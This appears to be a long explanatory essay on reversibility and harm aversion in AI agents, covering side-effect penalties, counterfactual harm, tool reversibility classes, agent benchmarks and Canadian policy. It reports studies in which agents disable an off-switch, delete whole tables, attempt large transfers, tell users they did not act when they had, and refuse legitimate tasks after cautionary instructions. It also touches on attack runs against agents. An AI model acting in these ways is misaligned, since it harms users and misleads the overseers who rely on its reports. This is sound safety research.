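Turner and colleagues base their argument for the penalty on a view of design as a repeated process in which people specify a reward, see what goes wrong and correct it. A correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what it needs to pursue the corrected goal. They suggest that λ, the weight on the penalty, can express how wrong the designer thinks the stated reward might be. If the reward already accounted accurately for every kind of damage, the designer would have no reason to add the penalty.

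Unlike relative reachability, the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. This matters when people try to switch the agent off. A shut-down agent cannot pursue any goal, so disabling the off-switch leaves it more capable than doing nothing would. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling the switch. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising gains can also obstruct changes that people want.

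Turner and colleagues compared several agents in five gridworlds, which involved the crate, a person in the way, an off-switch, the vase rescue and interference with a moving pallet. An agent that pursued only its task failed the first three. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed the off-switch and vase tests, but the full version of attainable utility preservation passed all five. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass if it used their baseline and penalised changes in both directions, so the comparison mainly supports those two choices.

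The method can also prevent an agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal ended the task, after which the agent could pursue none of its side goals. Finishing therefore incurred the full penalty of λ and earned a reward of 1, so agents with λ above 1 never finished.

Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside small environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to larger simulated worlds, using a single random side goal. The agent completed its task while avoiding many side effects.

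Recent work applies the idea to language-model agents. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the strength of a similar penalty during use to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen level, but they say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The *Ajar* benchmark (2026) uses reversibility to grade the defences around an agent instead of the agent's own choices. When a defence allows a tool call that it should have blocked, *Ajar* weights the error by whether the call's effect could be undone and how far it would reach. Failing to block a funds transfer therefore counts for more than failing to block access to read a calendar. *Ajar* cites relative reachability for the idea that reach can be measured.

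### Subtracting the harm an action causes

A penalty on changes to the world can apply even when nobody is worse off. *Counterfactual harm* starts from the person affected. An action harms someone if they would have been better off had the agent taken a *default action*, such as giving no treatment. The harm, h, is the size of that shortfall, and it is zero if the person is no worse off. A harm-averse agent maximises the expected value of

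U − λh

where U is the person's utility and λ is the agent's harm aversion.

The paper's first example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments result in 80% survival, so an agent that maximises survival ranks them equally. But half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. Treatment 1 has zero expected harm, so an agent that gives harm any positive weight λ will choose it.

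Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In the paper's second example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. The default is to leave the investment unchanged.

An agent that maximises the expected return multiplies Alice's investment by 20, so a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 loss. A risk-averse agent subtracts λ times the variance of the return. With λ = 0.002, it multiplies the investment by 2.5. Once λ is above about 0.0031, it cancels the investment rather than adding $10 to the return, because adding $10 would leave the variance just as high. It does not make this free $10 trade at any λ. The harm-averse agent ignores the risk that Alice had already taken, since it did not cause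 that risk, and never lowers her expected return.

But harm aversion doesn't guarantee caution. Raising the multiple by one adds $100 to the expected return and only about $8.33 to the expected harm, so the agent still multiplies the investment by 20 unless λ is above about 12. A designer who set λ at 1, so that harm counted twice as much as benefit, would leave Alice exposed to the $2,000 loss.

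The paper also applied the formula to a model of the drug aripiprazole, using data from earlier trials. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Near the best dose, harm in the model could be reduced by 90% with a loss of only 2% of the drug's benefit. This trade is attractive at almost any λ, but it comes from the shape of this drug's response curve and may not exist elsewhere.

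Harm aversion multiplies permanent and temporary losses by the same factor, so permanence counts only if U already includes how long a loss lasts. In the account example, if keeping the account is the default, λ = 1 has the same effect as the earlier weight of 2 on wrongful deletion. If deletion is the default, perhaps because the company removes every account that fails an identity check, the extra weight applies to missed fraud instead, and the threshold drops from 90% to 81.8%.

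### Choosing the default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, object to using no treatment as the default because a doctor who treats nobody would then count as harming nobody. Under the formula U − λh, the objection applies when λ is above 3. No treatment scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ. If Treatment 2 were the only one available, an agent with λ = 10 would let 50 of every 100 patients die rather than use a treatment under which 20 would die.

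Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a *default utility*, a level of well-being the person can reasonably expect. When an action causes a worse outcome, the harm is the shortfall from that level or from what another available action would have achieved, whichever is lower. For example, a waiter can expect a $20 tip on a $100 bill. A customer who has only $5 in cash and leaves all of it does no harm, because no larger tip was possible. A customer with $30 who leaves $20 also does no harm, though $30 would be better for the waiter.

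With a cure as the default, Treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die but would have survived under Treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms 20%. By the same reasoning, and assuming the treatments' effects are independent, leaving patients untreated harms 46%, so doing nothing no longer avoids responsibility.

The choice of default still decides many cases. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, while surgery offers a full cure, with a utility of 1, but carries a 1% risk of death, with a utility of 0. If the default is full health, the expected harm is 0.5 for medication and 0.01 for surgery, so a system that minimises harm recommends surgery. If the patient has become used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the expected harm is 0 for medication and 0.005 for surgery, so the system recommends medication. Beckers and colleagues see this as a way to avoid risking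 a bad outcome when a good enough one is certain. But with the lower default, the system would recommend medication even if the risk of death from surgery were one in a million, and it would do less for people who had grown used to poor health than for people who had not.

They also allow a system to replace probabilities with people's distorted estimates of them. In their example, driving at the speed limit carries a one in a million risk of a fatal crash per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk. Expected utility favours the slower speed on the numbers they give, but most people prefer the faster one. Treating the probability of a crash as zero reproduces this preference. A manufacturer that did the same would remove the only irreversible harm from the calculation, and its cars would cause one more death in every two million trips than at the slower speed.

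Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe a problem that arises when the default changes. In their hypothetical tuberculosis example, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed, and made that treatment its new default, could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

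The circle appears because the hospital counts the patients who are worse off but ignores how much worse off they are. On the paper's scale of outcomes, all three options have the same expected utility. The formula U − λh avoids the circle if the designer keeps one default, because each option then has a single score.

### Harm that nobody can observe directly

Even with an agreed default, a system's data never include both outcomes for the same person. A patient who dies after surgery might have lived on medication alone, but no trial can show what would have happened to that patient.

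*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends harm penalties to a series of decisions. It subtracts from the objective a multiple of the *harm rate*, the share of people for whom the chosen action turns out worse than a reference action. In the paper's example, four patients each need treatment twice. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of the treatments leave the patient worse off than medication would. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate from one half to one quarter.

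One method of estimating the harm rate from real data requires an assumption about how closely a patient's outcome under one treatment would match the same patient's outcome under the other. Suppose the better treatment is ahead by 1 on average, and outcomes under each treatment have a standard deviation of 1. The method's formula gives a harm rate of 24% if the two outcomes are unrelated and 1.3% if their correlation is 0.9. The data cannot show which correlation is right, so the method is meant to be used with a range of values. A designer who attached a large penalty to a harm rate based on a single assumed correlation might mostly be acting on a guess.

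The harm rate also counts a day of nausea and a death as one harm each. Li and colleagues define a *harm value* that includes the size of the loss, which suits irreversible harms better. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses counterfactual harm for a different purpose. It suggests that outsiders can roughly infer from data how much harm an AI system believes its decisions cause.

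### Learning with prospect theory's formulas

Other researchers have put human attitudes to risk into the objective. L. A. Prashanth and colleagues did so in *Cumulative prospect theory meets reinforcement learning* (2016), which *Policy Newton methods for Distortion Riskmetrics* (2025) cites among earlier work on learning with measures of risk. An ordinary agent maximises the average of its possible total rewards. An agent that uses prospect theory applies the theory's value function to each total, then replaces the probabilities with decision weights (*Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, 2025).

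Suppose a clean-up job has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of destroying an archive worth 100. Its expected value is 4.5, so an agent that maximizes expected value does the job. For an agent that uses Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, the gain contributes about 6.0 and the loss about −14.4, so it refuses. This second agent treats a permanent loss the same as a temporary one of the same size, because its value function does not distinguish between them.

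These formulas can make a machine's choices more like people's, which is most useful when the machine has to predict what people will do. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a way to train models of people with many different attitudes to risk, without data on any particular person. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), agents learn the payoffs of repeated games in the ordinary way but then choose the option with the highest prospect-theory value. A self-driving car could use such a model to predict what a nervous driver will do without adopting that driver's attitude to risk. Using the formulas to decide for people raises the earlier question of whether loss aversion is a preference or a mistake.

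An agent can also behave as if it were loss averse without copying anyone. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) studied simulated agents that simply maximised total reward in environments with a catastrophic state. When conditions tended to improve, agents near the catastrophe chose the safe option, even though the risky one had a higher immediate expected value. A loss that ends the process also deprives the agent of everything it could have gained later, as in the earlier example of the firm's only database.

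When conditions tended to get worse, the same agents gambled near the catastrophe, although the safe option had a lower immediate expected loss. Their reward function had not changed, but they had less future reward to lose. This gives designers a reason to include lasting consequences in the reward before they add a coefficient for loss aversion. It also means a system with an accurate reward may take its greatest risks when it is already failing. If those risks fall on other people, the reward has to include their losses too.

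### KTO and the training of language models

*KTO* (2024), by Ethayarajh and colleagues, applies prospect theory to training language models. Its method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), uses single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better.

For each answer, training starts from

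r = log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

If training has raised an answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.04, r is about 0.69. KTO compares r with a reference point, which *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) describes as the average divergence between the new model and the original across prompts. If that average is 0.2, r is 0.49 above the reference point. This counts as a gain if the answer is desirable and a loss if undesirable. A curve converts the difference into a value v, and training minimises the average of λ − v, where λ can differ between desirable and undesirable answers.

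KTO therefore borrows the reference point, the curved value function and the separate treatment of gains and losses, but leaves out decision weights. In the 2024 experiments, it matched or outperformed methods that learn from pairs, even though its labels contain less information. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that such methods may work partly because they reflect human biases, but also that no single training objective is best for every setting. The diffusion paper applied the method to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factually accurate.

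These results concern the quality of answers, so they do not show that a model trained with KTO is more careful about irreversible harm, or even that it is loss averse when it acts. The label also doesn't record how bad an answer was. An answer with a clumsy sentence and an answer that leads a user to erase the only copy of a file are both labeled undesirable. A designer could give the second kind a larger λ, but would first have to identify those answers in the training data. The larger λ would make the model less likely to produce similar answers, but it would not give the model an estimate of what the user would lose.

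## Extra checks before irreversible actions

A system can use an estimate of what a user would lose through a mistake to decide both whether to act and when a case needs more scrutiny.

### When a referral pays for itself

Suppose that the company in the account example can refer an account to a member of staff at a cost of 0.3, and that staff always decide correctly. As before, p is the probability that the account is fraudulent, L is the cost of a wrongful deletion, and the cost of keeping a fraudulent account is 1. Deleting has an expected cost of (1 − p)L and keeping has an expected cost of p. Referral is the cheapest option when both of these are above 0.3, which means when

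0.3 < p < 1 − 0.3/L

| | Keep | Refer | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion is permanent (L = 9) | p below 0.30 | p from 0.30 to 0.967 | p above 0.967 |
| Staff can restore accounts (L = 1.5) | p below 0.30 | p from 0.30 to 0.80 | p above 0.80 |

An account that is 90% likely to be fraudulent therefore gets a human review if deletion is permanent, but the system deletes it at once if staff can restore it. The rule uses no extra weight for this, and the additional scrutiny comes entirely from an honest estimate of L. The lower limit is the same in both rows because, near that limit, the alternative to a review is keeping the account, and the loss from keeping it doesn't depend on whether deletion is permanent. The company should never refer an account when L is low enough, which means below about 0.43 for a referral cost of 0.3.

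In decision analysis, the *value of information* is the most that someone should pay for an answer before deciding. A perfect answer about an account removes the decision's whole expected loss, so it is worth the smaller of (1 − p)L and p. This value is highest at the threshold where deleting and keeping have the same expected loss. The peak is 0.9 for a permanent deletion, at p = 0.90, and 0.6 for a restorable account, at p = 0.60. The value of information differs from quasi-option value, the benefit of postponing an irreversible act, because here the system pays someone to find the answer instead of waiting for it to arrive.

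A cheap review also makes the choice of weight matter less. A weight of 2 on wrongful deletion raises the upper limit for referral from 0.967 to 0.983. If nothing justifies that weight, the company wastes at most 0.15 on each extra account it reviews. Without referral, the same weight makes the system keep accounts that it should delete, which wastes up to 0.47 per account.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar cases

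These limits are only as reliable as the estimate of p. A system may assign an unusual account a 99% chance of fraud without good evidence, then delete the account without review. Learning systems normally correct such errors by trying actions and observing the results, but that is a poor way to learn about irreversible mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, and an agent that learns only by trying cannot predict which.

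Learning theory usually counts a falling error rate as success, which hides this problem. Suppose a learner makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million. Its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, but the number of mistakes keeps growing. If any of them could be fatal, the total is what matters. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so small risks build up, as they did for the agent working on a firm's only database.

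In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. To let the agent apply that advice elsewhere, they assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, and becomes less reliable as the situations become less alike. If a mentor has approved the deletion of last month's error logs, for example, the agent can probably delete this month's, but the approval is little evidence that it can safely delete a customer list.

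Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent must keep asking its mentor at a steady rate, or it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their second result applies when the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known class of rules that a system could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent can then ask less and less often, while its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

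That agent only has to stay safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where the agent cannot get back from some states and nobody resets it after a mistake. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Over time, its average reward approaches the mentor's and the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero.

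The guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. In the 2025 bound, the agent's total shortfall in reward grows as the number of decisions raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Cutting the average shortfall to a tenth therefore takes 10,000 times as many decisions with one dimension, and 10²² times as many with ten. This is a worst-case bound, and an agent may do much better in practice. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor's performance, so an agent with a careless mentor will be careless too.

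Both papers support referring unfamiliar cases to a human, even when the cost formula would not. The formula refers a case when p is in the middle of the range, but an unfamiliar case can have an unreliable estimate near 0 or 1. A company could therefore refer unfamiliar accounts whatever their score, at least while deletion is permanent. If accounts can be restored, it could let the system learn from some of its errors.

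### Labelling tools by what can be undone

An AI agent may have hundreds of tools, and its operator needs to know which of them do permanent damage. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five *Reversibility Classes* and applies them to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
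|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No outside effect | Act without asking | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4 | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without explicit permission | 115 |

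A call is R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or used the changed version. The class can depend on the details of a call as well as on the tool, and a call the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. Waghmare and Sufi stress that the classes describe recovery and don't measure how serious a harm is.

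The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with help from AI. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 of his ratings, or 50.7%, matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The 50.7% measures agreement rather than accuracy, because neither set of labels is known to be correct. The reviewer was a co-author, and for 139 of the tools he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, so it over-represented the classes that are hardest to judge.

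The disagreements still show where the definitions are unclear. The registry put 31 of the sampled tools in R1, while the review put only two there. Some of the differences depended on whether an outsider might have noticed the change, or on who could reverse it. Two careful operators could use the same five classes and let an agent do quite different things.

Tool makers already supply simpler labels through MCP, which lets them mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or open to the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and 118 of the results differed from the registry. The labels gave a higher class in 85 cases and a lower one in 33, partly because they cannot indicate compensation and so could never produce R2. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent had to ask for approval. Compared with the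 registry, the labels would remove the approval requirement for 20 tools and add one for 41.

Waghmare and Sufi then tested whether their system would interrupt people less often. Using 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they counted how often different rules would have stopped it to ask for approval. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, a simple rule that requires approval for writes but not reads would have stopped it 1,895 times. The new system would have stopped it 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without an interruption.

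This result is disappointing for a system based on reversibility, because the expected benefit comes from letting agents carry out restorable actions freely, and there were few such actions. When Waghmare and Sufi simulated automatic backups, only 15 of 59 file additions met the conditions, and the backups removed just one approval request from the harmless runs.

The new system did better against attacks. In 29 runs, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action that served the attacker. Their system would have stopped all 29, compared with 18 for the plain rule. But the other 11 depended on a separate feature, which treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read data. Without that feature, the new system also stopped 18. The comparison therefore supports tracking what an agent has read, but provides little evidence about the five classes.

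### When undoing causes the damage

In one of Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments, an agent made a mistaken edit to a file, and a person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the agent's backup removed the mistake but also erased the person's work in all four versions of the test. A more careful method merged the changes, removing the agent's edit and keeping the later one. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to sort out.

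Databases and code repositories had similar problems. Deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. In a shared code repository, the standard command for undoing the agent's latest change instead removed a colleague's newer change from the project's history. The agent's change stayed in place, and the colleague's file remained on disk.

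An undo command can therefore cause harm of its own, and it should pass through the same checks as any other action. The risk also grows with time. A backup that would restore a file perfectly one minute after a mistake may destroy a week of work if someone uses it seven days later. In the account example, L would rise as the user's colleagues built on the changed state, even if the backup stayed intact.

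Recovery can depend on details that a tool's label would not include. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text. Reopening a closed tab restored text from a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

### A score instead of a class

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) grades reversibility on a scale from 0 to 1. Before an agent changes anything, the system searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the change and scores each step using a hand-written description of the tools. The score for an exact inverse is the description writer's confidence in it. If a step only compensates for the change, the system reduces that confidence by a fraction for what the step fails to recover, so a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 give 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An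 irreversible step scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

The weakest-step rule makes a refusal easy to explain, because the system can identify the step that caused it. But the rule doesn't account for accumulated losses. Five compensating steps that each score 0.85 receive a total of 0.85, the same as one. The score also leaves out how much is at stake and how likely the action is to be right. Deleting an empty file and deleting a family's photographs both score 0 if there is no backup.

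Kang and colleagues tested their system with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. It raised four models' scores for the airline by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but lowered five models' scores for the shop. The largest drop, from 0.455 to 0.213, was for a model that the system often stopped from processing returns and exchanges, though Kang and colleagues note that such requests can be legitimate.

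The airline gains may not come from the reversibility score. In one test, Kang and colleagues removed almost all of the system's information about undoing airline actions, so it blocked nearly every change. The task score still rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 gain with the full system. Weak models may do better on these tasks when something stops them from acting. The researchers add that task scores don't directly measure prevented harm.

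Unlike the referral in the account example, a block does not depend on p. If a customer has clearly asked to return a pair of shoes, the return is very likely right, and its irreversibility is a weak reason to refuse. The cost formula lets the system permanently delete an account once p is above 0.967. A reversibility score would be more useful if the system treated it as evidence about L and combined it with an estimate of whether the user wants the action.

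### Agents that do not stop to ask

These outside controls could be less necessary if agents recognised for themselves when to pause, but they often fail to. *Designing for Doubt* reports an example from a catalogue of 26 types of failure compiled by Microsoft's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems. An agent asked to "get rid of" a particular record misreads the instruction and deletes the entire database table. The example doesn't show how often this happens.

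*Designing for Doubt* attributes such failures partly to *compliance bias*, the incentive for agents to proceed when they lack the information or permission to do so safely. Many tests score only whether the agent completed the task, so an agent that guesses a missing record number correctly gets the same credit as one that checked it. Some tests give zero both to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. These tests penalize asking as heavily as a serious mistake, so an agent that learns from them has no reason to ask.

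*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both how often agents act when they shouldn't and how often they hold back when they should act. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task has a single change that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask, such as a missing detail or conflicting sources. The agent scores a point only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%.

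The agents were no more careful when their actions would change something. They correctly held back on 58.5% of tasks that called for a change and on 61.8% of tasks that called only for information. Some of the changes were presumably easy to reverse, so the comparison doesn't show how agents treat permanent ones. But it suggests that designers can't rely on a model to be more careful just because it is about to alter a record.

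Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little. In 115 of the runs where the agent should have held back (2.6%), it acted and then told the user that it had not. A user who believes this has no reason to look for damage, so even a reversible action may go uncorrected.

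### Acting more freely when an act can be undone

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied requests such as cancelling "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations match. By their standard, an agent may act if it has seen that only one record fits, if the user has settled which record is meant, or if it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

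Whether agents cancelled a reservation depended heavily on what the search showed. Agents using 36 models from before the latest generation cancelled in 20% of runs when the search listed both reservations, and in 54% when it listed one but mentioned that there were two. In the latter case, the newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, always looked up the second reservation and never cancelled. But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, these models cancelled in at least 93% of runs.

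In the runs above, cancellation was described as permanent in the tool's description. Zhao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with 13 of the earlier models after making cancellation reversible and adding a tool to restore the booking. Agents that had held back acted more often. Under one type of instruction, the share of runs in which they acted rose by 21 to 44 percentage points for four of them. Yet of the 12 agents that acted when the search mentioned a second reservation, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those runs. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat this test with the newest models, which may behave differently.

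An agent can reasonably act more freely when a mistake is reversible, since L is lower, but it shouldn't act silently, because a user who doesn't know about a mistake can't ask anyone to fix it. Suppose that a wrongly deleted account has an L of 1.5 if the user finds out in time and 9 otherwise. If the agent tells half of its users and the rest never find out, L is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.25. The upper limit for referral then rises from 0.80 to about 0.943, close to the limit for a permanent deletion. An agent that acts first should therefore have to report what it assumed, and the company should base L on how often users recover their accounts.

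### Checks that bring new information

Telling an agent to be careful is the easiest check to add, but it often makes the agent cautious in the wrong cases. Zhao and colleagues added a line that told agents to act only within what the user's words authorised, and to ask if more than one record matched. Seven of the 36 earlier models used it well. Sixteen became so reluctant that they acted in at most a quarter of runs even when the search listed a single matching record.

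Zhao and colleagues also prove that if everything an agent can read is the same whether there are one or two matching records, no instruction can make it hold back more in one case than in the other before it asks the user. A useful check must therefore reveal something that differs between the cases.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate a better check in a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. They then changed the search to ask for the customer's street and return an account only if the street matched. By design, this eliminated the wrong changes when the customer answered truthfully. The agents completed 66.5% of tasks with this check, compared with 66.0% when only one customer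 had that name and postcode. The check needed one short answer from the customer and no human reviewer.

*Designing for Doubt* tests a check that runs outside the agent. The check intercepts each tool call and looks for three problems: a required detail is missing, the agent can't confirm the current state of the system, or the user has not authorised a binding action. A separate model judges whether the user gave permission. If the call fails the check, the system asks for what is missing, tries one limited verification, or hands the case to a person.

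The test used 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones in which the user had given permission. With no safety instructions, GPT-4o stopped in 53.3% of the hazardous scenarios and completed 79.2% of the safe ones. When given written instructions to be careful, it stopped in 83.3% of the hazardous scenarios but completed only one of the safe ones (4.2%). With the outside check, it stopped in 90.0% of the hazardous scenarios and completed 91.7% of the safe ones. But written instructions made GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models both safer and more useful. Because there were only 24 safe scenarios, each one changes the completion rate by about four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

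### When a review is worth less than it costs

Real reviews are slower and less reliable than the perfect review assumed in the first calculation. The table shows how these delays and errors change the range of accounts worth referring when deletion is permanent. Each review still costs the company 0.3.

| Review | Refer when p is between |
|---|---|
| Always correct and immediate | 0.30 and 0.97 |
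| Wrong in 5% of cases, in either direction | 0.54 and 0.96 |
| Approves half of proposed deletions without looking | 0.87 and 0.93 |
| So slow that fraudsters do half their damage first | 0.60 and 0.92 |
| Slow, but the account is paused at a cost of 0.2 to genuine users | 0.42 and 0.97 |

Habitual approval does the most damage in these examples. If the reviewer approves more than two-thirds of proposed deletions without looking, no account is worth referring, and the company would do better to delete or keep each account automatically and save the expense. Where the law requires human review, the company has to give reviewers enough time and information to disagree.

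Waghmare and Sufi's study shows how easily approval can become routine. Sufi approved the AI's suggested ratings in batches, and some were mistaken. One rated a browser search tool as having no effect, even though the tool could save its output to a file. Sufi had helped write about the classification system he was assessing and had no customer waiting, so he had more reason to examine each suggestion than a clerk has to examine each of hundreds of requests a day.

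Each request to approve a harmless action therefore uses attention that a reviewer could give to a permanent one, and may teach the reviewer to approve everything. The cost formula helps because it removes some reviews as well as adding others. When staff can restore accounts, the system stops referring those with p above 0.80. *Designing for Doubt* also recommends that a request name the exact action and its consequences, so that the user approves something concrete. Neither that paper nor Waghmare and Sufi's measures how carefully people read such requests.

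Delay matters most when waiting itself causes harm. Pausing an account, as in the last row of the table, stops a fraudster at once but can harm a genuine user, as can the bank's hold on a suspicious transfer. If the harm to genuine users would be far greater than 0.2, the company should review the account sooner or leave it open until the review.

Labeling a permanent deletion as reversible is worse than the opposite mistake. Take an account with p = 0.85. If the system labels the deletion reversible but staff can't restore the account, it deletes the account at an expected loss of 1.35, when a perfect review would have limited the loss to 0.3. If it labels a reversible deletion permanent, it sends the account to review at a loss of 0.3, when immediate deletion would have had an expected loss of 0.225. The first error adds 1.05 to the expected loss, 14 times as much as the 0.075 added by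 the second. The system should therefore refer this account if there is more than about a 7% chance that the deletion is permanent.

This supports Waghmare and Sufi's decision to treat unrecognised calls as irreversible. Treating every tool that way would be a poor policy, because so many requests would encourage people to approve them out of habit. *Designing for Doubt* describes accurate labelling as manageable for an agent with a small, fixed set of tools, but warns that labelling hundreds of varied tools requires experts and people with the authority to set policy.

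## How laws and published policies use reversibility

Some governments, courts and AI companies already have policies that account for reversibility in different ways. Most of these policies apply more scrutiny to decisions that could cause irreversible harm, rather than giving that harm more weight.

### Canada's four levels of impact

Canadian federal departments must follow a directive when they use software to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Before using a system, the department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system in one of four levels, and higher levels have stricter requirements.

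The April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* described each impact level by the size of the effects and by how reversible and lasting they would often be.

| Level | Size of impact | Usual effects | Expert review before launch | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | None | System may decide | None |
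| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert | System may decide | None |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | Human | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | Human | Treasury Board |

The last three columns list only forms of scrutiny. The directive requires people to examine the system before launch and, at the two higher levels, to make each final decision themselves. It does not require the system to give a wrongful refusal more weight than the harm it does to the applicant.

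The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* keeps the same minimum numbers of experts and calls for at least two independent reports at Level IV. It suggests allowing one to three months for a review. Reviewers start by checking the department's answers to the questionnaire, because a wrong answer could put the system at the wrong level and exempt it from checks it needs.

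A level applies to a whole system, whereas the referral rule in the account example applied to one case at a time. When deletion was permanent and the referral cost was 0.3, that rule deleted an account without review if it was 99% likely to be fraudulent, because the expected loss from deletion was 0.09. A Level III system has to refer even that case to a human. By the cost formula, the referral is 0.21 worse than deletion, but the formula leaves out the value to the applicant of having a person answer for the decision.

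### How many points reversibility is worth

On the earlier version of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, the Secretariat told departments that levels "are distinguished based on criteria of reversibility and expected duration". The current page, dated 28 May 2026, defines each level only by size of impact, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", but adds that levels also vary with duration, reversibility, the context in which the system operates and the risk attached to its data.

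Reversibility is now one of 65 risk questions, which together carry up to 169 points. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the department four options for describing the effects of a decision: reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. A separate question covers how long the effects could last, from "brief" to "perpetual".

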